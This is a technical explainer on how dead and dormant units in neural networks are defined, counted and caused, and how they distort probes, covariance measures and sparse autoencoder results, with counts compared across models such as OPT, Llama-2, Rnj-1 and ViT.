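# How dead and dormant units distort interpretability and probing measurements

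## What are dead and dormant units, and how are they counted?

A neural network consists of layers of units. Every unit multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the total. For inputs x, weights w and bias b, the output is h = φ(w·x + b), where φ is the activation function. Units between the network's input and its final output are hidden units, and their outputs on a given input are the network's activations. In many trained networks, some hidden units output zero, or nearly zero, on every input tested. Researchers call these units dead. They call a unit dormant if its average output is very small compared with that of the other units in its layer.

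A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Each layer adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each token's vector separately, expanding it into a wide layer of hidden units and projecting the result back. Interpretability researchers usually mean these hidden units when they write "neurons". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe each unit's contribution as its activation times one fixed vector. A unit with zero activation therefore adds nothing to the residual stream for that token.

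Inactive units matter because most interpretability methods treat activations as data. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer holds that information in an easily readable form. Covariance measures start from a table of how each pair of units varies together across inputs. Researchers use them to estimate how many dimensions a layer uses or to compare two layers.

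Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. Networks seem to represent more features, meaning properties of the input, than a layer has dimensions, by giving the features overlapping directions. This is superposition, and an SAE is an attempt to undo it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, write the method as two steps:

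z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

Here x is the activation vector, and z is a longer vector of numbers called latents, most of which the function σ sets to zero. The vector x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, a sum of the few dictionary directions whose latents are active. Like a unit, a latent is a weighted sum followed by a threshold, so it can be dead in the same way.

### Two definitions that can disagree

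Under the stricter definition, a unit is dead only if it is silent throughout a stated sample. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied this definition to OPT, a family of open language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted an MLP unit as dead if its output was exactly zero on every one of more than 20 million tokens. A unit is live if it is not dead under the counting rule in use, so here a single non-zero output makes a unit live.

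Dormancy is a matter of degree. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that learn to play games and control simulated bodies by trial and error. They gave each unit a score, its mean absolute output divided by the average of that quantity over the layer:

sᵢ = mean|hᵢ| ÷ (average of mean|hₖ| over all units k in the layer)

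A unit is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold τ. Sokar and colleagues describe the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but their formula makes them average 1, so a threshold of 0.1 means a tenth of the average unit's output. They used τ = 0 to diagnose the problem. Their remedy gives dormant units new incoming weights, and they used 0.1 for most experiments with it because the agents performed better than with 0 or 0.025. That supports using 0.1 in training, but it is weak evidence that units below 0.1 are idle.

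A made-up layer of four units, observed on 1,000 inputs, shows how the two definitions can classify the same unit differently. All four use an activation function that outputs zero for any negative total.

| Unit | Outputs on 1,000 inputs | Mean absolute output | Score | Dead? | Dormant at τ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 on 500 inputs, otherwise 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | No | No |
| B | 3 on 650 inputs, otherwise 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 | No | No |
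| C | 5 on 10 inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| D | 0 on all inputs | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The layer average is 1, so each unit's score equals its mean output. Unit C is dormant even though it produces the largest outputs in the layer, because an average cannot distinguish a unit that fires rarely but strongly from one that is always weakly active. Units like C are common enough to matter. Voita and colleagues found many live units in the early layers of OPT that respond only to one token or a few related ones.

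C's status also depends on the other units in its layer. If A and B each averaged 0.2, the layer average would drop to about 0.11 and C's score would rise to 0.44, well above the threshold, even though C's outputs had not changed. The disagreement disappears at τ = 0, because a unit's mean absolute output is zero only if it outputs zero on every input.

### Why "zero" sometimes needs a threshold

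A ReLU unit outputs its total input z when z is positive and exactly zero otherwise, so testing whether it is silent doesn't require choosing a cut-off. GELU, a smoother alternative, outputs z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) interprets this as the average output of a unit that passes z on only if z exceeds a random threshold. When z is −2, GELU outputs about −0.05, while ReLU outputs 0. For very negative z, GELU's output approaches zero but never reaches it.

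Many recent language models use SwiGLU, in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, give the output of unit i as

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the unit's "gate" and "up" weights and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), another smooth relative of ReLU. This product is exactly zero only if one of the two sums happens to be exactly zero, which almost never occurs on a whole sample. A count of exact zeros in such a model would come out near nil whatever the units were doing.

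Singh and Sajjad (2025) faced this difficulty in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, which compared models before and after storing their weights at lower precision. They kept the exact-zero rule for a ReLU model. For GELU and SiLU models, they counted a unit as dead if its activation stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 across the dataset. This rule is workable, but the band is wide relative to these functions' negative range. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a unit's output falls below −0.1 only when its input to GELU is roughly between −1.5 and −0.25. Negative outputs can also be functional, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found for one SwiGLU-type unit.

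Fixed bands and dormancy scores also depend on how a unit's weights are scaled. Dividing a SwiGLU unit's up weights by 100 and multiplying its output vector by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes the unit's activation 100 times smaller, possibly small enough to fall inside a fixed band. The unit's dormancy score also drops, unless every other unit in the layer is rescaled the same way. Only a test for exact zero is unaffected by rescaling.

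The definition of a dead unit also varies with the activation function. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate criterion for each family: near-zero output for ReLU, low output relative to the batch for Swish (also called SiLU) and Leaky ReLU, and output close to the limits of +1 or −1 for tanh. A tanh unit stuck at 1 therefore counts as "effectively dead", even though its output is as large as a tanh unit can produce. Percentages of dead units are not directly comparable between models with different activation functions.

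### Counting by gradients and updates

Some researchers count units by whether they can still learn. Training adjusts weights in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes with a given quantity. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the form of the dormancy score but replaces each unit's mean absolute output with the mean size of its gradient. It counts a unit as inactive if this score is at or below τ.

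Liu and colleagues compared two scores for choosing which units to reset, one based on activation and the other on gradient. On simple ReLU networks, resetting units by either score worked about equally well. On BRO-net, a newer design with shortcut connections and normalisation, the scores picked out different units. While an agent learned to make a simulated dog walk, the activation score selected many units with large gradients for resetting and missed others whose gradients had faded. They blame normalisation layers, which rescale outputs across a whole layer, and the merging of several branches before the activation function, which hides what each branch contributed. Leaky ReLU also causes trouble because it lets a fraction of each negative total through.

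Dewulf and colleagues call a unit dead during training if its gradients and weight updates both stay small. They could not observe the training of finished models, so for those they froze the weights and collected gradients for a thousand steps. They then counted a unit as dead if it met two conditions. Its "leverage", which measures how large an update its incoming weights would receive from the training algorithm Muon, had to be under 1% of the average for both the gate and the up weights. Its root-mean-square activation had to be under 5% of the layer's median. Most units in the first model they examined met both conditions or neither, but in later layers a noticeable share had low leverage and large activations. Such a unit may have finished learning, and Dewulf and colleagues acknowledge that after training it is hard to tell a dead unit from one that represents a stable feature.

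The activation count is the relevant measure for probes, covariance measures and SAEs. These methods read outputs from a frozen network, so a unit with strong, varying outputs affects them whether or not it could still learn. Gradient counts are more useful for explaining why units stop activating.

### What silence on a sample can establish

No finite sample can show that a unit never fires. Voita and colleagues allow that their dead units might respond to patterns too rare to have turned up in their data. How rare is easy to work out. Suppose a unit fires on a random token with probability p. The chance that it stays silent on N independent tokens is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that silence leaves open at 95% confidence:

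p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0. With N at 20 million, a silent unit could still fire on up to one token in about 6.7 million. The confidence level applies to each unit separately, so if 10,000 units all fired at exactly that rate, about 500 of them would be counted as dead.

The bound is weaker for real text because neighbouring tokens are not independent. They share a document, a language and usually a topic. If the 20 million tokens came from 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a unit fired only in documents about chess, the sample would offer only 20,000 independent chances to catch it. Never seeing it fire would then rule out only rates above one document in 6,700. The bound also covers only text like the sample. Voita and colleagues drew on encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics, Reddit posts, legal texts and medical abstracts. Dewulf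 and colleagues repeated their test on web text, code and mathematics and found nearly the same dead units each time, which makes a specialised role for those units less likely.

Counts of dead SAE latents need the same scrutiny. Simon and colleagues call a latent dead if it never activates on 100,000 held-out examples. During training, they use a window of 256,000. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, uses a million samples. The last column below applies the 3/N rule to each window, treating the samples as independent.

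| Work | What it counts | Observation window | Highest firing rate that silence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | MLP units | over 20 million tokens | 1 in 6.7 million |
| *SynthSAEBench* | SAE latents | 1 million samples | 1 in 333,000 |
| Simon and colleagues, training | SAE latents | 256,000 examples | 1 in 85,000 |
| Simon and colleagues, evaluation | SAE latents | 100,000 examples | 1 in 33,000 |

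A latent that fires on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 independent tokens, so it would probably count as dead. An MLP unit that fires at the same rate has only about a two-in-a-billion chance of never firing in a sample of 20 million, so it would almost certainly count as live.

A short window makes sense during training, where it is used to trigger repairs. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a latent that has not fired in the last w training steps receives an extra training signal, which does little harm if the latent is not actually dead. The number of tokens in a window of w steps depends on the batch size. At the 4,096 tokens per step that Simon and colleagues used, 256,000 examples is only about 63 steps.

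Silence over a short window is not enough to show that a latent is permanently dead. Simon and colleagues provide some further evidence, since the dead fraction in their SAEs levelled off by about 100,000 examples across several kinds of model, so a somewhat longer window would have changed little. However, their standard dictionary had 8,192 latents, and larger dictionaries have more room for rare features. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 131,072 latents and suspect that some of the inactivity they saw reflects too little data. They suggest that features for particular names or obscure facts may appear only once in several million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* reports observing that some latents it had counted as dead still fired occasionally, at intervals far longer than the window.

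## Why do units stop activating during training?

A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example gets no gradient, so its own learning cannot bring it back. The chain rule shows why. Write the unit's input sum as z = w·x + b, its output as h = max(0, z) and the network's error as E. The gradient for the weight on input j is

∂E/∂wⱼ = ∂E/∂h × ∂h/∂z × xⱼ

The middle factor is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If z is negative on every example, the incoming weights and the bias all have zero gradient. The outgoing weights stop learning too, since their gradients are proportional to h, which is 0.

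The unit recovers only if something else changes z. Weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can do this if the unit has a positive bias that does not shrink as well. Earlier layers can also do it by changing the inputs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) may show this in agents that learned the Atari game Breakout. Of the 64 ReLU units in their first dense layer, the number that were live fell to between 15 and 23 within about 500,000 steps, then rose to between 43 and 55 by 50 million steps. The earlier layers were learning throughout, though Norton did not test whether they caused the recovery. The count also includes only units that fire on at least 1% of game screens, so some of the units that came back may never have been fully silent.

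If the earlier layers are frozen, changes in their outputs cannot reactivate a silent unit. This applies to SAEs because researchers train them on the activations of a finished network. However, SAE latents share a bias that can still change, and this revives some of them, as a later section explains.

### Inputs that lie far from zero

Many units are silent before training starts. Simon and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose one input is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A unit with a weight of +0.01 on the large input gets +10 from it, which outweighs the other inputs, so the unit always fires. A unit with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Only units whose weight on the large input is close to zero respond to the other inputs.

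The general argument splits the input sum in two. Let μ be the average input vector. At the start of training the bias is zero and w is a random vector of length 1, so

z = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every example, and the second varies. The dot product of a random unit vector with any fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d, where d is the number of inputs. The first term therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across units. For a typical unit, the second term has a standard deviation of about S/√d across examples, where S, the spread of the inputs, is the square root of their summed variances. The ratio of the first standard deviation to the second is the offset, γ = ‖μ‖/S.

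A unit is silent on N examples if its constant part is so negative that even the largest upward swing of the varying part leaves z below zero. If the varying part is normal, the largest swing in N examples is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. For 100,000 examples, C is about 4.26. The unit is therefore dead if w·μ is below −C × S/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of w·μ gives

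P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of inputs cancels out, so the formula applies equally to narrow and wide layers. The table gives its values for 100,000 examples. By symmetry, the number of units that are always on equals the number that are always off.

| Offset γ | Never active | Always active | Active on some inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 61% |
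| 15 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The dead share cannot exceed 50% because, at a very large offset, only the sign of w·μ matters, and a random w is as likely to point towards the mean as away from it. The other half of the units are live under any counting rule, but they add little nonlinearity, because a unit that is on for every input passes its sum through unchanged and so is linear on that data.

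Simon and colleagues tested the formula on artificial activations, and the share of dead units followthe predicted curve whether they changed γ through the mean or through the spread. Across 454 layers of real language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of SAE latents with always-negative input sums was 0.82. The formula sometimes overstates the dead share because real activations can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, a protein model, the largest deviation in 100,000 examples was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 for a normal distribution. At γ = 10, using 8 instead of 4.26 lowers the predicted dead share from 34% to 21%. The formula is therefore best read as an upper bound on the share of units that are silent at the start of training.

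An ordinary ReLU layer by itself produces an offset too small to be dangerous. Its outputs are never negative, so their mean is above zero, but γ is only 0.68 if each input sum is a standard normal variable. A large offset needs some component that barely changes from one input to the next, such as a bright, static background in a game. Norton passed game screens through three convolutional layers with random weights and found that, when the pixels' offset was at least 1.5, the output's offset was between 0.65 and 1.35 times that of the pixels.

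The offset also depends on the inputs used to calculate it, so a reported offset is hard to interpret without knowing what they were. For the same six random Breakout encoders, it was about 3 on a mixture of expert and random play but between 13 and 18 on random play alone.

### Deaths after training begins

Trained layers can lose well over half their units, which the argument about random weights cannot explain. To study what happens after initialization, Norton trained SAEs on activations from one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The original activations had an offset of 0.904, which Norton raised by shifting them along their mean direction while holding their overall size constant. Each SAE trained for 20,000 steps, and a latent counted as dead if it never activated on 400,000 held-out tokens. The table compares the measured share of dead latents with the share the formula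 predicts at the start of training, using C = 4.57 for 400,000 tokens.

| Offset | Predicted dead at the start | Measured dead after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean removed) | 0% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 (original) | under 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 1.8 | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| 3.6 | 10% | 83.7% |
| 7.2 | 26% | 99.1% |

The gap between the columns suggests that most of these latents died during training, and direct counts support this. At the two highest offsets, most of the latents that ended up dead were live at the start, and most were already dead by step 50.

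The sparsity penalty complicates this result. With overall size held constant, a larger mean leaves less room for variation, so the same penalty weighs more heavily on the part of the signal that carries information. Norton repeated the experiment with a penalty scaled to the varying part, and again with no penalty. The share of dead latents still rose overall from the original offset to eight times that value, but it dipped slightly between some levels, so the result failed a test Norton had set in advance. Without a penalty, many latents died even at the original offset, and Norton could not explain why.

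The evidence from other networks is limited to counts at the end of training, which don't show when units died. In a reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random weights that feeds a trained layer, fewer of the trained layer's units stayed alive as the offset rose (rank correlation −0.908). In small image classifiers with frozen random encoders, increasing the encoder's biases raised the median offset from 1.1 to 3.3 and reduced the median number of live units from 58 to 19 out of 64. At an offset of 3.3, the formula predicts that only about a quarter of units start below even a 1% firing rate, so many of the 45 dead units probably died during training.

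Subtracting the mean has the opposite effect, raising the median number of live units from 10 to 195 in classifiers with 256 hidden units. In a separate set of runs, applying layer normalisation to the input sums just before the ReLU raised the number from 7 to 250. Layer normalisation centres and rescales the sums across a layer's units, separately for each example, so it does not simply remove the average over the data. In the classifiers, changing the offset also changed the size of the inputs, and Norton did not separate the two effects. Only the SAE experiment held size constant, so it is the best evidence that the offset itself kills units during training.

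### Large steps

Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's size. A weight usually moves by at most about the learning rate, η. The change in the unit's input sum is

Δz = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + … + Δwₙxₙ

If every term has the same sign, the terms add up to about η × n × the typical input size, where n is the number of inputs (the fan-in). Norton cites measurements by Kosson and colleagues showing that weight changes do line up with inputs early in training. In Norton's Breakout agents, η was 0.00025. The first dense layer had 3,136 inputs, so one step could move a sum by about 0.78 times the typical input size. The next layer had 64 inputs, which gives 0.016.

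A large offset could make a large step more harmful. When all the inputs lie close to the same distant point, a change in the weights moves z by nearly the same amount on every example, so one bad step can push z below zero on all of them. The same step would lower z on some examples and raise it on others if the inputs surrounded zero. Norton did not test whether the two effects compound.

In the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of dead latents depended on the learning rate. With the offset at its original value, 0.2% of latents were dead at a learning rate of 0.001 and 40.7% at 0.003. Removing the mean reduced the share at 0.003 to 0.5%.

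The evidence that the damage grows in proportion to fan-in is weaker. In Breakout agents with frozen encoders, the first dense layer lost a median of 75% of its units and the second lost 27%. The first layer lost the larger share under 12 of 15 counting rules, but the second did under the two strictest cut-offs on average output. The larger loss in the first layer also fits a rival explanation from Shvetsov and colleagues, in which earlier ReLU layers accumulate more negative weights. Dividing the first layer's learning rate by 49, the ratio of the two fan-ins, raised its median number of live units from 14.5 to 43. This supports the idea that step size matters, but it does not establish how steps scale with fan-in.

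Norton tested the scaling more directly by measuring how fast the learning rate must fall, as fan-in n grows, to keep the same number of units alive. If the rate must fall as 1/nᵃ, the argument predicts a = 1. The estimate for the image classifiers was 1.16, or 0.92 without the largest fan-in. The estimate for the SAEs was 0.67, just outside the range of 0.7 to 1.3 that Norton had set in advance as a pass. Norton then noticed that the full-size SAE inputs were still in GPT-2's own coordinates while the smaller ones were random projections, a difference that affects Adam. Rotating the full-size inputs changed the estimate to 0.97. The correction is sensible, but it came after the test had failed, and the classifier experiment also followed earlier attempts with other designs. The case for the offset is stronger because raising it reduced the number of live units in every kind of system tested.

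Adam can also take unusually large steps for units that rarely fire. When a unit hasn't fired for a long time, both of Adam's running averages decay almost to zero. At Adam's usual settings, the next gradient moves a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate. Momentum keeps moving the weight on later steps, for a total of about 30 times the learning rate. Simon and colleagues describe how such an update can make a latent stop firing again immediately. They cite earlier work in which a version of Adam that updates these averages only when the gradient is non-zero substantially reduced such deaths.

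### Small steps under Muon

The ReLU argument depends on a gradient of exactly zero. Units in SwiGLU layers almost always have a nonzero gradient, and Adam's rescaling turns even a consistently small one into a step of normal size. Muon, an optimiser that developers increasingly use for large language models, does not rescale each weight separately, so some units can receive smaller updates than others.

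For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average M of recent gradients and factorises it as M = UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each direction. Muon then drops Σ and updates the weights along UVᵀ, so the update is equally strong in every direction.

Equal strength in every direction does not mean equal updates for every unit. In an MLP block's gate and up matrices, row i holds the incoming weights of unit i, and there are more rows (m) than columns (n). The squared lengths of the rows of UVᵀ add up to n, for an average of n/m, but a single row can be almost zero. Dewulf and colleagues call the squared length of row i its leverage, ℓᵢ. Row i of M is row i of U multiplied by ΣVᵀ, so it is at least σ_min times as long as row i of U, where σ_min is the smallest singular value. Rearranging gives

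ℓᵢ ≤ (‖Mᵢ‖ ÷ σ_min)²

In a layer with four times as many units as inputs, the average leverage is 0.25, which corresponds to an update of length 0.5. A unit whose row in M is 1% as long as σ_min has a leverage of at most 0.0001 and an update no longer than 0.01, a fiftieth of the usual length. Such a small update barely changes the unit, so its gradients tend to stay small, and so does its next update. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the unit's outgoing weights then also receive weak gradients, which would reinforce the loop. If σ_min is itself close to zero, the bound allows large updates and the argument no longer applies.

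In the models trained with Muon, units split into two groups by leverage, one near n/m and the other near zero. The split formed early and then hardly changed, and the units with the lowest leverage did not recover. The pattern was the same in networks that used squared ReLU instead of SwiGLU.

Dewulf and colleagues tested this explanation with row normalisation, rescaling every row of the update to the same length, but only for matrices with more rows than columns. The dead units disappeared in all their settings, and validation loss in models with 340 million parameters fell from 2.591 to 2.561. Leverage also evened out. They measured it on M, before the rescaling, so the method did not guarantee this result, which means that the gradients themselves had become more equal. This is good evidence that unequal updates caused the units to die.

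Square matrices don't need this correction, because their UVᵀ already has rows of equal length. In a matrix with more rows than columns, rescaling every row to length 1 disturbs the equal treatment of directions, because such a matrix cannot have both rows of length 1 and perpendicular columns of length 1. The Aurora optimiser alternates between the two requirements, using a smaller common row length that makes them compatible.

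### Sparsity penalties

Some training methods are designed to push units towards zero. An L1 penalty adds λ times the average absolute activation to the network's error. It pushes an active unit's output down equally hard whether that output is large or small, so the unit stays active only where it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty. If the penalty drives the unit's pre-activation below zero on every input, the penalty's gradient vanishes along with the gradient that could have made the unit useful.

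*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) used this penalty to run language models with fewer computing resources. The main test model had 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 units in each MLP layer, with ReLU on the gate. Without the penalty, an average of 911 units per layer were active on each token. At the recommended setting, λ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, the average was 29, with almost no change in accuracy on standard tasks.

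At that setting, over 30% of units were inactive, and stronger penalties raised the share. Cetin and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it never activated during a training step of about a million tokens. They describe these units as permanently inactive, but by the 3/N rule such a unit could still activate on one token in 350,000.

Most of the deaths occurred within roughly the first thousand steps, when the penalty was already at full strength but most units had had little time to learn anything useful. To test whether timing was the problem, Cetin and colleagues trained a model without a penalty for 5,000 steps and then phased one in over another 5,000. Almost no units died, but even with λ raised to 3 × 10⁻⁴, an average of 108 units were active per token, so the delay eliminated much of the sparsity.

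Their other remedy kept the penalty in place from the start. After every step, they found the units whose gate output had been zero throughout and replaced their gate weights with a blend of 90% old weights and 10% random noise. This also removed nearly all the dead units, but the average number of active units per token stayed at 29. Very sparse activity therefore doesn't require many dead units, since the same amount of activity can be spread over more units. However, some of the revived units may fire only because of the noise, and average task accuracy rose by just 0.4 percentage points, too little to show that the revived units were useful.

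An L1 penalty can kill SAE latents even when the activations have no offset. Simon and colleagues centred the activations of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, so that an SAE started with no dead latents. With the strongest penalty they tried, about 80% of the latents were dead by the end of training.

### Moving targets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, units can continue to go dormant throughout training. Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units at τ = 0 rose steadily as DQN agents, which learn to predict how much future reward each action will bring, trained on Atari games.

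During this kind of training, the agent meets new situations as its play improves. Its targets, the values it learns to predict, also change, because DQN computes them partly from a delayed copy of its own network. To separate these effects, Sokar and colleagues trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games. The number of dormant units still grew, but it fell when they also replaced the changing targets with fixed random ones. Similarly, dormancy in an image classifier declined while the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the experimenters reshuffled them during training. These controls suggest that changing targets are the main cause of dormancy and that changing inputs contribute little.

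Sokar and colleagues' experiments do not show how a moving target silences a unit. If the optimiser is Adam, gradients may shrink as the network fits its current targets, then suddenly grow when the targets change, producing oversized steps. One result is consistent with this explanation: when they made more weight updates for each step of play, more units went dormant and the agents played worse. Zero gradients under ReLU explain only part of the dormancy, because switching to another activation function reduced it only slightly.

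Dormant units in these agents mostly stayed dormant, whereas many in Norton's Breakout agents became active again. The studies used different learning algorithms, examined different layers and counted units differently, so we can't tell which of these differences explains the contrast. The contrast means that a count taken at one point in training is a poor guide to the count at another.

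## How common are inactive units in the networks people study?

Published counts of dead units range from none to every unit in a layer. They can differ as much between two layers of one model as between two models, so a percentage for the whole network is a poor guide to any particular layer.

### Early counts

In OPT-66B, the largest model that Voita and colleagues examined, more than 70% of the units in some layers were dead. All the dead units were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead units, and live units fired least often in the layers with the most dead ones.

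Voita and colleagues explain this by the number of patterns each layer has to represent. Early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as particular words, and there are few enough of these that a wide layer can give many of them a unit each and still have units left over. Later layers represent more abstract properties, which far outnumber the units. The explanation fits the growth with size, but Voita and colleagues did not test it by changing only a layer's width.

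One member of the family, with 350 million parameters, had no dead units. Size cannot be the reason, because both smaller and larger models followed the usual pattern. This model applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP block, whereas the others apply it before. The placement of normalisation is the obvious candidate explanation, but a single model is weak evidence.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found dead units while trying to describe what units in image classifiers respond to. They counted a unit as dead if its activation never reached 0.01 on their test images. In ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, every MLP unit in the last block was dead. Deleting the entire block did not change the model's accuracy. This result is stronger evidence than the count because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

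Two related models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32, had 5.3% and 6.6% dead units in their last blocks. These smaller figures are harder to interpret, partly because the rule sets no lower limit. A GELU unit whose output varied between −0.17 and 0 would count as dead. Oikarinen and Weng also recorded the last block only at the class token, the one position that the classifier reads, so a unit that fires only on image patches would look dead. Such a unit makes no difference to the classifier, but it would matter to someone training an SAE on the patches.

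### Newer language models

Singh and Sajjad counted dead units in the first, middle and last blocks of six language models. In OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that uses GELU, more than a fifth of the units in the first block were dead, but almost none in the other two. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models had almost none in any of the three blocks. Storing the weights at lower precision changed these figures by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so a count from a compressed model should hold for the original.

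Singh and Sajjad suggest that Llama, Mistral and Qwen have few dead units because they use SiLU. But SiLU alone can't be enough to prevent dead units, because the SwiGLU networks that Dewulf and colleagues trained with Muon also use it and still had them.

The near-zero counts also don't show that nearly every unit matters. A SwiGLU unit counts as live if its gate half leaves the ±0.1 band just once, so a live unit could still contribute very little. The inputs were prompts from a handful of benchmark tasks, and a unit is more likely to stay inactive on such narrow text than on a broad sample. The figures for OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 might therefore be lower on general text. The narrow sample is unlikely to explain the near-zero figures, because it would tend to raise them.

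Dewulf and colleagues looked at two released models whose developers used Muon. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and 524,288 MLP units, split evenly across 32 layers. About 5,630 of these units, or 1.1%, were dead. In every layer after the tenth, less than 0.1% of units were dead. If all the dead units were in the first ten layers, those layers would average 3.4% dead units.

Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, many small MLPs called experts replace the one large MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Only the first layer has an ordinary MLP, with 8,192 units, and 28.6% of these were dead. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead units in the experts. This fits their account of Muon, because the shape of the experts' weight matrices gives every unit an equal update.

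In both models, the dead units were nearly the same on every dataset. Rnj-1 had between 5,626 and 5,633 dead units on each of four collections of web text, code and mathematics, and at least 99.8% of the units in each count were dead on all four. Low activation in Rnj-1 mostly coincided with low leverage, so a rule based on activation alone would probably give a similar count.

Thedailypac's *Tilde Research Introduces Aurora* (2026) reports a larger figure for Muon, which it says causes over 25% of MLP units to die permanently, as early as step 500 of training. This figure describes training runs monitored by Tilde Research, the company behind Dewulf and colleagues' work, and is not an estimate for released models. Rnj-1 has less than a twentieth of that share, and Laguna's 28.6% looks similar but applies to one layer.

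The same caution applies to the figure of over 30% from Cetin and colleagues, whose sparsity penalty most released models do not use.

### The counts side by side

The table lists the released models. It gives the optimiser only where the source states it.

| Model | Activation function and optimiser | Rule for "dead" | Sample | Share dead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | ReLU | Always exactly zero | Over 20 million tokens of mixed text | Over 70% in some early layers | Voita and colleagues |
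| OPT-350M | ReLU | Always exactly zero | Same | None | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | Always exactly zero | Benchmark prompts | First block 23.4%, middle 0.2%, last 0.1% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | GELU | Always within ±0.1 | Benchmark prompts | First block 21.5%, middle 0%, last 0.01% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | Always within ±0.1 | Benchmark prompts | First block 0.05%, others 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
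| Mistral-7B | SiLU | Always within ±0.1 | Benchmark prompts | First block 0.02%, others 0% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen2.5-3B and 7B | SiLU | Always within ±0.1 | Benchmark prompts | 0% in all three blocks | Singh and Sajjad |
| ViT-L/16 | GELU | Never reaches 0.01 | ImageNet validation images | 100% of the last block | Oikarinen and Weng |
| ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32 | GELU | Never reaches 0.01 | Same, class token only | 5.3% and 6.6% of the last block | Oikarinen and Weng |
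| Rnj-1 | GeGLU, Muon | Low leverage and low activation | Four text, code and mathematics datasets | 1.1% of all units | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Muon | Low leverage and low activation | Four text, code and mathematics datasets | 28.6% of the first layer | Dewulf and colleagues |

These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the rules for counting a unit as inactive differ. The dead units in OPT output exactly zero, whereas those in Rnj-1 only have to average less than 5% of their layer's median. None of these studies applied Dewulf and colleagues' rule to Llama-2 or the ±0.1 rule to Rnj-1, so the gap between the two models could come partly from the rules. Comparing OPT-6.7B with Llama-2-7B is only slightly safer, since their rules also differ. Comparisons between layers of the same model are much safer because the rule and the sample stay fixed.

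The choice of sample can matter even more than the rule. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained small image classifiers with six ReLU layers of 4,096 units each. They counted a unit as dead for a class if it fired on none of that class's training images. The table gives their results for the last hidden layer, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Images per class | Dead for the average class, before training | Partway through | At the end | Dead for some classes but not others, at the end |
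|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,000 | 19% | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 | 21% | 10% | 29% | 79% |
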